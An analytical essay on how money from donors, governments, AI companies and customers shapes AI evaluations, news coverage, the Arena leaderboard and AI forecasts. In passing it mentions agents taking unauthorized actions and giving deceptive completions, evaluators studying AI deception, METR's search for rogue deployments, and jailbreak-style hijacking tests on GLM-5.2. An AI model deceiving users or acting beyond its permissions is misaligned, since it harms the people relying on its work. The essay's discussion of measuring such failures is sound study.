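NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published in May, was much drier than CAISI's previous report on DeepSeek. It doesn't quote a minister or call anyone an adversary. It found that the new model was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

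This time CAISI found that the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American one, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, and said so in a heading. In September 2025 it had reported the reverse, also in a heading. The evaluators apparently followed the data both times, although the 2025 heading referred to American "models" when the finding was based on only one.

Even with honest evaluators and a fixed test there are several ways to present a gap. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were

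10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high.

The same results can be described accurately in several ways. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93% chance, which sounds far worse than being eight months behind. In mathematics, the two models were within four percentage points of each other on all three tests.

Britain's AISI asked instead how far open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in hacking. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out about four months before it. The two institutes' measurements agree, even though NIST presented a race between countries and AISI a comparison of open and closed models. The agreement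 carries some weight because the British government has less reason than the American one to promote American companies. It isn't fully independent evidence, since the institutes share methods and tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together that July.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model, though it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

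CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking for Chinese censorship in December 2025, but its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no such score. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why and connected the change with the centre's lack of a permanent leader (Khanna, 2026). The order to pause publication can't explain the omission from the DeepSeek report, which came out a month before anyone reported the order. Staff shortages, a decision that the test was poor or a wish to avoid offending China could each explain it.

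### When the government is also the customer

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

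The government can declare a supplier a security risk, and it also tests the supplier's products, so this dispute differed from most disagreements between a customer and a supplier over terms. A government that relies on a model has reasons to keep its faults quiet, some of them good, since publishing a weakness in software that soldiers use could help an enemy. But if it is in a dispute with the developer, it also has a reason to publicise those faults. If CAISI had published a harsh report on Claude that spring, many readers would have seen it as revenge, however good the tests were.

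The quarrel may have affected CAISI anyway. In April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Khanna writes only that "many believe" this. Burns would also have overseen tests of his former employer, which was a legitimate concern, but officials could have kept him out of work on Anthropic without dismissing him.

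CAISI's scores show no obvious sign of the dispute. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI listed Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the top scorer on five of nine ability benchmarks, without comment. High ability scores don't show that a model is safe, though, and CAISI has not published a full report on Claude's safety.

The roles also overlap in less visible ways. CAISI has agreed to help the federal purchasing agency evaluate AI before the government buys it. Companies also help to develop the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the company is contributing expertise to evaluation methods at both institutes. This will presumably improve the methods, but Microsoft's own models may later have to pass the resulting tests. In August, senators asked the administration how it decides when to limit access to an advanced model. The Office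 of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requests public standards for these decisions, with a classified annex if necessary. If nobody outside the government knows what counts as failing a test, companies can't easily challenge it and the public can't judge it.

Britain also mixes the roles. According to AISI, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI and used to lead a team at OpenAI. The Prime Minister may want OpenAI to invest in Britain in the same month that AISI wants to publish damaging test results for an OpenAI model. AISI's report on Astra suggests that the institute can still criticise OpenAI, but one report can't show how often anyone hesitates to do so.

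### Public grants with company money in them

AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects, an average of at most £450,000 each. Some of the money comes from AI companies, and the project's partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

As with the companies' own AI Safety Fund, pooling the money makes it harder for any one company to punish a critic. But all the companies can support this programme enthusiastically, because they need to solve alignment in order to sell more capable systems. A ministry that wants to supplement its budget with company money will find that easiest on subjects the companies already like.

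### What public money can and can't secure

Governments have knowledge that private evaluators can't buy. To judge whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester may need information that only a few cleared officials are allowed to see. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with the country's cyber defence centre. But because of this secrecy, a government may be unable to publish its most important findings, and it could also classify findings that are merely embarrassing.

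Public institutes can be large, too, and they don't have to sell anything. AISI can spend months on a method that no company has asked for and then give the software away. But a government can also choose to spend very little, as CAISI's budget shows. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors who are free of political as well as commercial influence, partly so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

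Government bodies are also vulnerable to elections and reshuffles. Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors and changed its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought being closer to the President might bring the centre more money, but critics feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

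Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, though Congress would still have to approve the money in each yearly budget. Unless the law also gave the director a fixed term and the staff a right to publish, a future administration could keep the centre open and still control what it tells the public.

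## What do advertising, subscriptions and product sales reward?

An organisation that earns its money from customers depends less on donors, AI companies and governments. But it has to produce something to sell to those customers, who are often not the people who read its findings. Many news sites give articles away and sell their readers' attention to advertisers. Chatbot Arena's operator, now called Arena (formerly LMArena), publishes its rankings for free and sells more detailed results to businesses, including the AI companies it ranks.

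### News that depends on clicks or renewals

Advertisers usually pay a news site according to how many people see or click on their adverts. If a site earns $10 per thousand page views, a $20,000 investigation of an AI company's safety tests needs two million views to pay for itself, whereas a $100 rewrite of someone else's story needs only 10,000. Advertising therefore rewards cheap stories that many people open, which depends heavily on the headline.

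Upworthy, a website famous for click-bait, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained data from 22,743 of these experiments. Their main analysis used the 12,448 that met criteria they had set in advance. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

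Random assignment makes this good evidence that the wording caused the difference, but the effect is small. On average, 1.39% of people who saw a headline clicked on it. One more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 people.

The experiments don't show whether news sites exaggerate the dangers of AI. They cover one website, and they varied the headlines rather than the articles or the choice of stories. A negative headline also isn't necessarily alarming. The most common negative word was "wrong", so "Why the AI doomers are wrong" would count as negative, and a site looking for clicks could attack people who warn about AI as easily as it attacks AI companies. Publishers evidently don't always write whatever gets the most clicks, since Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones even though negative words worked better.

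A publisher that sells subscriptions needs its readers to renew. A newsletter with 2,000 subscribers at $200 a year earns $400,000, enough to pay a few specialists to follow AI closely. It doesn't need a mass audience, but it would lose $40,000 a year if one subscriber in ten left. Subscribers could leave over a careless scare story or over an accurate story they didn't want to hear. Reporting that a danger is overblown is risky if most subscribers work in AI safety, and reporting that it is real may be risky if most of them invest in AI companies. Readers who use the information to make decisions, such as which AI model to buy, have more reason to pay for bad news because being wrong costs them money.

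### When AI companies and their critics pay for journalism

Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, which use them to train models or answer users' questions. Vox Media, which owns The Verge, signed such a deal with OpenAI in 2024. The publisher's reporters then have to cover a company that is also a customer, and an editor might worry about whether it will renew the deal.

A licensing deal isn't by itself evidence that a publisher's coverage changed. A good test would compare the publisher's articles about the AI company before and after the deal with those of similar publishers that had no deal, as Jiang and colleagues did with bond ratings when S&P began charging issuers. Counting critical articles alone could mislead, because AI companies may prefer deals with publishers that already cover them favorably.

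AI companies also give newsrooms money. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, over two years. In an earlier programme, OpenAI and Microsoft each committed $2.5 million to pay for AI fellows at American city newspapers and other local outlets (Nieman Lab, 2024). OpenAI (2026) has since announced a programme that begins with two journalism schools.

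Much of this money helps journalists use AI rather than investigate it. Tom Rubin, who oversees OpenAI's content deals, told Axios that the partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". If a newsroom found the tools unreliable, its sponsor might not welcome a story about it.

Groups worried about AI risk pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays mostly early-career reporters to spend several months covering AI at outlets such as Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, because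 the Future of Life Institute appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, but according to Tani it didn't object to the reporting itself. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people familiar with the arrangements at several outlets said the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows. Tani thinks editors should be wary of accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. He also says fellows have produced real scoops, and that some of their work has been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations and declined.

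The money has a clearer effect on how many people cover AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. NBC might not have paid for another AI reporter itself. By paying for AI reporters when newsrooms are cutting staff, a donor can increase the amount of AI coverage without suggesting any stories.

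### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena's visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Simply ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair, because a model could do well by facing weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

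1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

Two models with the same score should each win half the time. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, and their scores differed by 17 points. A lead of that size means an expected win rate of 52.4%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. The method can also rank models that haven't been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time.

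These votes measure what people prefer, which isn't always what is true or safe. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject may choose the friendlier answer without noticing that it is wrong. A company could take advantage of this by entering a version of its model tuned to win votes. In April 2025 the leaderboard included a version of Meta's Llama 4 that LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). LMArena said it would add the version that the public could download.

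### Who pays for the rankings

Arena began as a university research project and became a company in April 2025. That September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives AI companies and other businesses detailed results based on its users' votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena has to keep persuading them to order more. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

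Arena's business depends on its voters, but they aren't its paying customers. In *$100M in eight months*, chief executive Angelopoulos thanks them for more than 82 million votes, which he says help keep the platform free and independent.

Arena resembles a credit rating agency, but AI companies don't have to pay to appear in its public ranking. When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Arena also has a strong financial reason to keep the ranking credible, since AI companies would pay less for its analysis if nobody cared where they ranked.

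Arena still makes many decisions that affect its largest customers, including how to define a score. On 30 September 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it changed its measure of how well AI agents follow a user's directions. The old version counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena said the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and the old score missed this advantage. The new measure is more sensible, and Arena explained it publicly, but the change probably also raised the scores of models from companies that are likely customers.

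### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues objected that private testing let companies publish only their best scores. Besides Meta's 27 versions, they counted ten privately tested versions from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic labs. They also found that Chatbot Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%.

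Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent results. In one place, testing 20 versions adds about 50 points, and in another, testing only ten adds about 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten about 1.5, so the first result implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. Arena complained that the researchers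 chose the spread arbitrarily, and the discrepancy supports that criticism.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, random variation in a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high.

But companies rarely test identical versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions, which scored 38 points apart, although some of that gap could have been luck. Arena sees no problem with choosing a version that really is better, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful.

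Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena's data improves a model in general. When they increased the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This suggests that a company can make its model better at Arena's kind of question without making it much better at anything else. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the live leaderboard.

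Part of the argument was about what counts as an open model. Arena accused the researchers of saying that open models appeared in only 8.8% of comparisons when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose developers have withheld other material, such as the training data. Together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

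Arena has since made several changes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it began adjusting scores to account for how often each model appears. In September it began marking scores as "preliminary" for models it had tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrived. This went further than its original promise, which covered only companies that tested more than ten versions at once.

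Arena didn't adopt the researchers' most important recommendation, to publish every score. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several versions, get the results privately and decide which version to release.

New votes gradually correct a lucky score. If a score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, and every vote counts equally, another 3,000 votes will cut the error to about 10 points and another 27,000 will cut it to about 2. But AI companies routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch a model, as The Next Web notes, so the score gets much of its publicity when it is least reliable.

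Arena's sales can't have caused the practices that Singh and colleagues found, because their data ended five months before the paid service began. To find out whether sales have had an effect since then, an outsider would need to know which companies are customers and how much they spend.

### Evaluators that also sell protection

An evaluator can also earn money by selling tools that reduce the risks it studies. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies deception by AI systems and also has a monitoring product. Such sales can make an evaluator less dependent on donors, but they give it a reason to emphasise the danger its product addresses.

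An evaluator might get $6 million a year in grants and another $4 million from selling a monitoring tool to 80 businesses for $50,000 each. Each customer would supply only 0.5% of its income, so none could put much pressure on it. The sales would also help it survive the loss of a large grant and make it easier for its staff to study a question that donors dislike.

Suppose the evaluator then publishes a report on whether AI agents deceive their users. An alarming report might win ten new customers, worth $500,000 a year, and a reassuring one might lose ten. The evaluator could get the more profitable result without inventing anything, by testing agents on tasks where they misbehave most, putting the worst example first, or studying only the failures its tool can catch. An evaluator that depends on an AI company for access has the opposite incentive, to make the company's models look safer.

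Customers can check some of the seller's claims. A bank that uses the tool for a year will find out whether it catches real mistakes or mostly raises false alarms. A claim that the tool would stop a rare catastrophe is much harder to check. The bank may also keep what it learns private, and then its better monitoring adds little to public knowledge.

If OpenAI were a major buyer of the tool, the evaluator would again have a reason to keep OpenAI happy, much as Arthur Andersen's consulting work gave it a reason to please Enron.

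### Which risks customers will pay to understand

Markets are good at supplying quick comparisons between products. Arena adds new models to its rankings throughout the month and uses the same method for models from dozens of developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report was much more thorough, but METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. A business that must choose a supplier this week may get more practical help from Arena.

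Customers will also pay for some information about risk. According to Arena's changelog, in October 2026 it launched the Alignment Index, a ranking that uses real work sessions to measure problems with AI agents, such as "unauthorized actions" and "deceptive completion". A business that plans to let an agent edit its files has reason to want this information, and Arena makes the ranking public.

This kind of ranking works best for common failures. In June, Angelopoulos reported that Arena's agents were handling more than five million turns a month. If an average session had ten turns and Arena divided the sessions equally among 50 models, each model would have about 10,000 sessions a month. A failure that occurred once in every hundred sessions would appear about 100 times in a month, while one that occurred once in a million sessions would have a 1% chance of appearing. Ordinary users' sessions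 also can't show what an AI company's unreleased models do inside the company, which is where METR looked for rogue deployments.

Customers also have little reason to pay for information about harm to other people. Imagine an AI failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the model has 1,000 business customers and each would lose $1 million, their expected loss is $100 each a year, or $100,000 in total. They wouldn't pay for a $1 million study, even if it could prevent all $10 million of expected damage. An insurer that had to cover the wider damage would have more reason to pay for it.

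Information about distant risks is hard to sell for a similar reason. A business choosing a model for next year gains little from a study of what AI might do in ten years, although some people trade on such forecasts in prediction markets. News sites can attract a large audience with a frightening story about a distant danger, but the story earns the same advertising revenue whether or not anyone has studied the danger.

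## Who pays for forecasts about AI, and how does that shape them?

Most published forecasts about AI come from nonprofits funded mainly by donations, or from exchanges where people bet on events. Donors and traders want answers to different questions, and neither can easily check an answer about the distant future.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) describes two grants to FRI worth $10.08 million over three years. A further $1.07 million helped create a panel of AI experts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

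Metaculus runs a website that combines forecasts from anyone who signs up. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to it totaling about $11.9 million, nearly all for developing the platform.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it doesn't name. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project (2025) reported receiving $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

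Epoch AI, which has both donors and clients, extrapolates trends in computing and AI ability.

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of roughly 30%. Investors have put billions of dollars into each, according to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post by a former top forecaster on Manifold. Such exchanges usually earn their income from trading fees. Manifold is similar but mainly uses play money, and it has received grants and investments from effective altruists.

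The post puts effective altruist spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million and argues that nobody can point to decisions that clearly improved as a result. FRI's chief executive replied that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised national security officials, but he said most of the details are confidential, which leaves outsiders unable to weigh that evidence. As a public example, he said Coefficient Giving funded better AI tests partly because FRI had forecast that most existing ones would soon be too easy for AI. Coefficient Giving has also commissioned research from FRI to guide its grants, so one of FRI's main funders is also a customer.

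Coefficient Giving closed its dedicated forecasting fund on 30 March 2026. It still pays for some forecasting through other funds, such as its AI fund, so it is probably now harder to get money for questions outside its chosen causes.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. To calculate it, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a model by June and a 30% chance that a government will block it. The company releases the model in May and no government objects. The two scores are

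(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09,

for an average of 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% will always score 0.25.

This formula penalises exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90%. A forecaster who changes a forecast to please a funder will therefore tend to get a worse record, provided the question settles while people still care about the record.

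A claim about 2040 can't be checked until then. Open Philanthropy's three-year grants to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) end in 2028, so a forecaster with similar grants could receive four more before anyone knew whether the claim was right.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even once the outcome is known. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts to estimate, for different rates of AI progress, the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. The median answers were 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% with slow progress. If two people gave those figures for the same question and no catastrophe happened, their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0000006. One forecast is more than twelve times the other, but the gap between their scores is so small that a slightly lucky guess about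 next year's election would outweigh it.

Forecasts that depend on a scenario have another weakness, because nobody can score a forecast that assumes slow progress if progress turns out to be rapid. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored, because nobody would be alive to score it.

FRI also asks questions whose answers will be known sooner. The same experts predicted that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2026 would be $31 billion with rapid AI progress and $25 billion with slow progress. Accuracy on questions like this is some evidence of good judgement, but a person who understands fraud statistics may have no special insight into the risk of extinction.

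### Which questions get asked

Donors have paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's $10.08 million was partly for estimating existential risks and finding early warning signs of them. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) lists better forecasts in the donor's own areas, such as AI and biosecurity, as a reason for the grant.

FRI's mid-2026 survey covered six main subjects:

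- a global catastrophe caused by AI;
- a global catastrophe from any cause;
- an AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage;
- losses from cybercrime;
- large democracies becoming authoritarian;
- governments restricting the release of an AI model on safety grounds.

The other common topic is when powerful AI will arrive. Of the twelve posts the AI Futures Project published between the end of December 2025 and early October 2026, five were mainly about this or about whether progress was on schedule. Another three set out or developed policy proposals.

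Donors have also funded forecasts on less alarming questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers company valuations and hiring, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes AI's effects on relationships and creative thinking. FRI planned to follow its survey on catastrophe with one on AI's benefits.

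Companies mostly seem to want to know what AI can do and how much people will use it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists eight projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Seven involve testing models or building and checking benchmarks, and the eighth is a joint report on an unstated subject. The investment firm Sequoia commissioned research on how AI improves with more training by trial and error, and an electricity research institute worked with Epoch AI on the energy demands of AI training. None of these projects is plainly about catastrophe. But Epoch AI is known for benchmarks, so it attracts clients who want them, and FRI says it has worked with AI companies on biological risks in projects it can't describe publicly. The published lists may therefore understate how much companies want to know about danger.

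Exchanges need questions that attract trade and settle soon. *Forecasting is Way Overrated* estimates that prediction markets handle around $500 billion of trades a year, and says typical questions are about how individual basketball players will perform or whether the price of bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. If an exchange charged 1%, someone who bet $100 on each of the 288 five-minute bitcoin questions in a day would pay it $288. A $100 bet on what AI will do by 2040, held until it settled, would earn the exchange $1.

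Manifold removes this filter by letting users write their own questions, but users don't necessarily choose important ones. For example, the post mentions a question about whether somebody would find a girlfriend by the end of the year.

Cheap AI forecasts may give payers less control over which questions get asked. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. A team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer an obscure question, whereas anyone can ask an AI system. Researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

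People can also profit from good forecasts by betting on them instead of publishing them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a start-up founder describes an AI forecaster that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The trades presumably made some prices more accurate, but the founder had a strong reason to keep the reasoning behind them secret.

### Why a market price can misstate a danger

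Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a certain disaster within four years. A contract that pays $1 if it happens would seem to be worth 30 cents. But the buyer must wait four years for the money and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so the most they will pay is

$0.30 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.26.

The delay affects sellers too. A seller at 26 cents has to put up the remaining 74 cents and wait. A seller who agrees that the chance is 30% won't accept less than about 40 cents. Between 26 and 40 cents, nobody who holds this view will trade, so the price depends on people who think the chance is higher or lower.

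The delay can keep the price too high for unlikely events. A seller who thinks the chance is 2% would still want about 16 cents, because a lower price would return less than the 4% available elsewhere. So a price of 12 cents on a distant AI disaster doesn't necessarily mean that informed traders think the chance is 12%.

Exchanges can largely fix this by paying interest on the money tied up in open bets. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and Polymarket began similar payments in 2025 for certain long-running questions. At 4% interest, our buyer would pay 30 cents again, though someone who expected to earn 15% from AI shares would still want a discount.

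Interest doesn't help if the winnings might be worthless. Suppose that in half of the cases where the disaster happens, the buyer is dead, the exchange has collapsed or money no longer buys anything. Only a 15% chance of a useful payout remains, and the buyer will pay

$0.15 / 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.13.

This assumes that the buyer's other savings would keep their value in the disaster. If the disaster would destroy those too, keeping the money elsewhere is less attractive, and the buyer will pay about 15 cents. Either way, a price around half the buyer's own estimate makes the disaster look much less likely than the buyer thinks it is.

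An exchange could offer $2 instead of $1, but it can't choose the right multiple without knowing how often the winnings would be worthless, which is part of what traders disagree about, and no multiple is large enough for extinction. Two people can get round the problem privately if the sceptic pays the worrier now and the worrier promises to repay a larger sum if the world is still here in 2040, though the sceptic has to trust the worrier to repay. An exchange could remove this risk by holding the full repayment as security, but that would defeat the purpose of the arrangement, which is to let the worrier spend the money before the disaster.

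### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, the group announced a much larger change.

The November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is about when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, previously gave even odds that it would happen before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

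Their most important evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. A simple calculation from METR's measured figure of 1.9 gives nearly the same answer:

1 + 0.80 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

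The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range (1.3) and 2.6 at the high end (3), so the evidence is consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a large one.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's published chart of how much of its research AI was doing gave late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Restricting their main model to cases with a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 gave February 2027. These results aren't independent confirmations, because several rely on METR's estimate or on evidence from Anthropic. Before the news, the main model had also given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, even on Kokotajlo's settings.

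No AI company is among the group's main funders, but Anthropic controls the evidence that mattered most to the group's forecast. Anthropic redacted parts of that evidence, so neither the forecasters nor their donors could fully check it.

A sceptic might suspect that alarming forecasts attract money. The timing is compatible with this. The AI Futures Project reported $4.49 million in new funding within six months of publishing *AI 2027*. The November update calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund supports the group, would presumably welcome that. Bak-Coleman includes FRI in the network of shared donors and staff that he criticises.

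But donors could have funded the forecasters for their views without changing those views. Donors who already feared fast progress had good reason to fund people who expected it, much as drug companies funded cardiologists who already preferred the convenient test. The forecasters also want policymakers to act, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. That aim could make early dates attractive to them even if nobody paid them.

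The AI Futures Project's behaviour suggests that it isn't simply selling alarm. In February 2026 it published an assessment showing that progress had been slower than in *AI 2027*, and in August it could have announced a dramatic change but didn't. Donors evidently pay for sober forecasts too. FRI has received far more from Open Philanthropy than the AI Futures Project reported raising in 2025, and FRI's results are often less alarming. For example, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

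A better test would follow many forecasters over several years and compare how their funding changed after they moved their dates earlier or later. If donors rewarded earlier dates regardless of accuracy, the charge would be much stronger.

The November change also persuaded some people only partly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should have become shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report and complains that others should have changed their minds months earlier.

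### What the track records show

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compare their scenario with what happened and discuss a separate survey in which people forecast how AI would progress in 2025.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on a software test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
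| *AI 2027*: a $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025, for OpenAI |
| Survey: best score on the same software test by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies | About half the outcome | About twice the forecast |

Overall, they judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a later update raised the figure to about 75%. They graded their own work, and the result depended on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February. Still, they used the less flattering figure as their headline, which a group trying to look prescient would be unlikely to do.

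FRI's chief executive writes that typical experts and superforecasters have often made the opposite error, underestimating how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Donors supported both the forecasters who predicted too much progress and many of those who predicted too little, so donor money hasn't pushed every forecast in one direction. These records cover test scores and revenue over a year or two, so they provide little evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is better.

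AI companies also make forecasts, and they have an interest in persuading investors and recruits that their technology will soon be very powerful. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a date but puts the chance of the prediction coming true at around 6%, using its own more precise definition of "powerful AI". It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that people could check.

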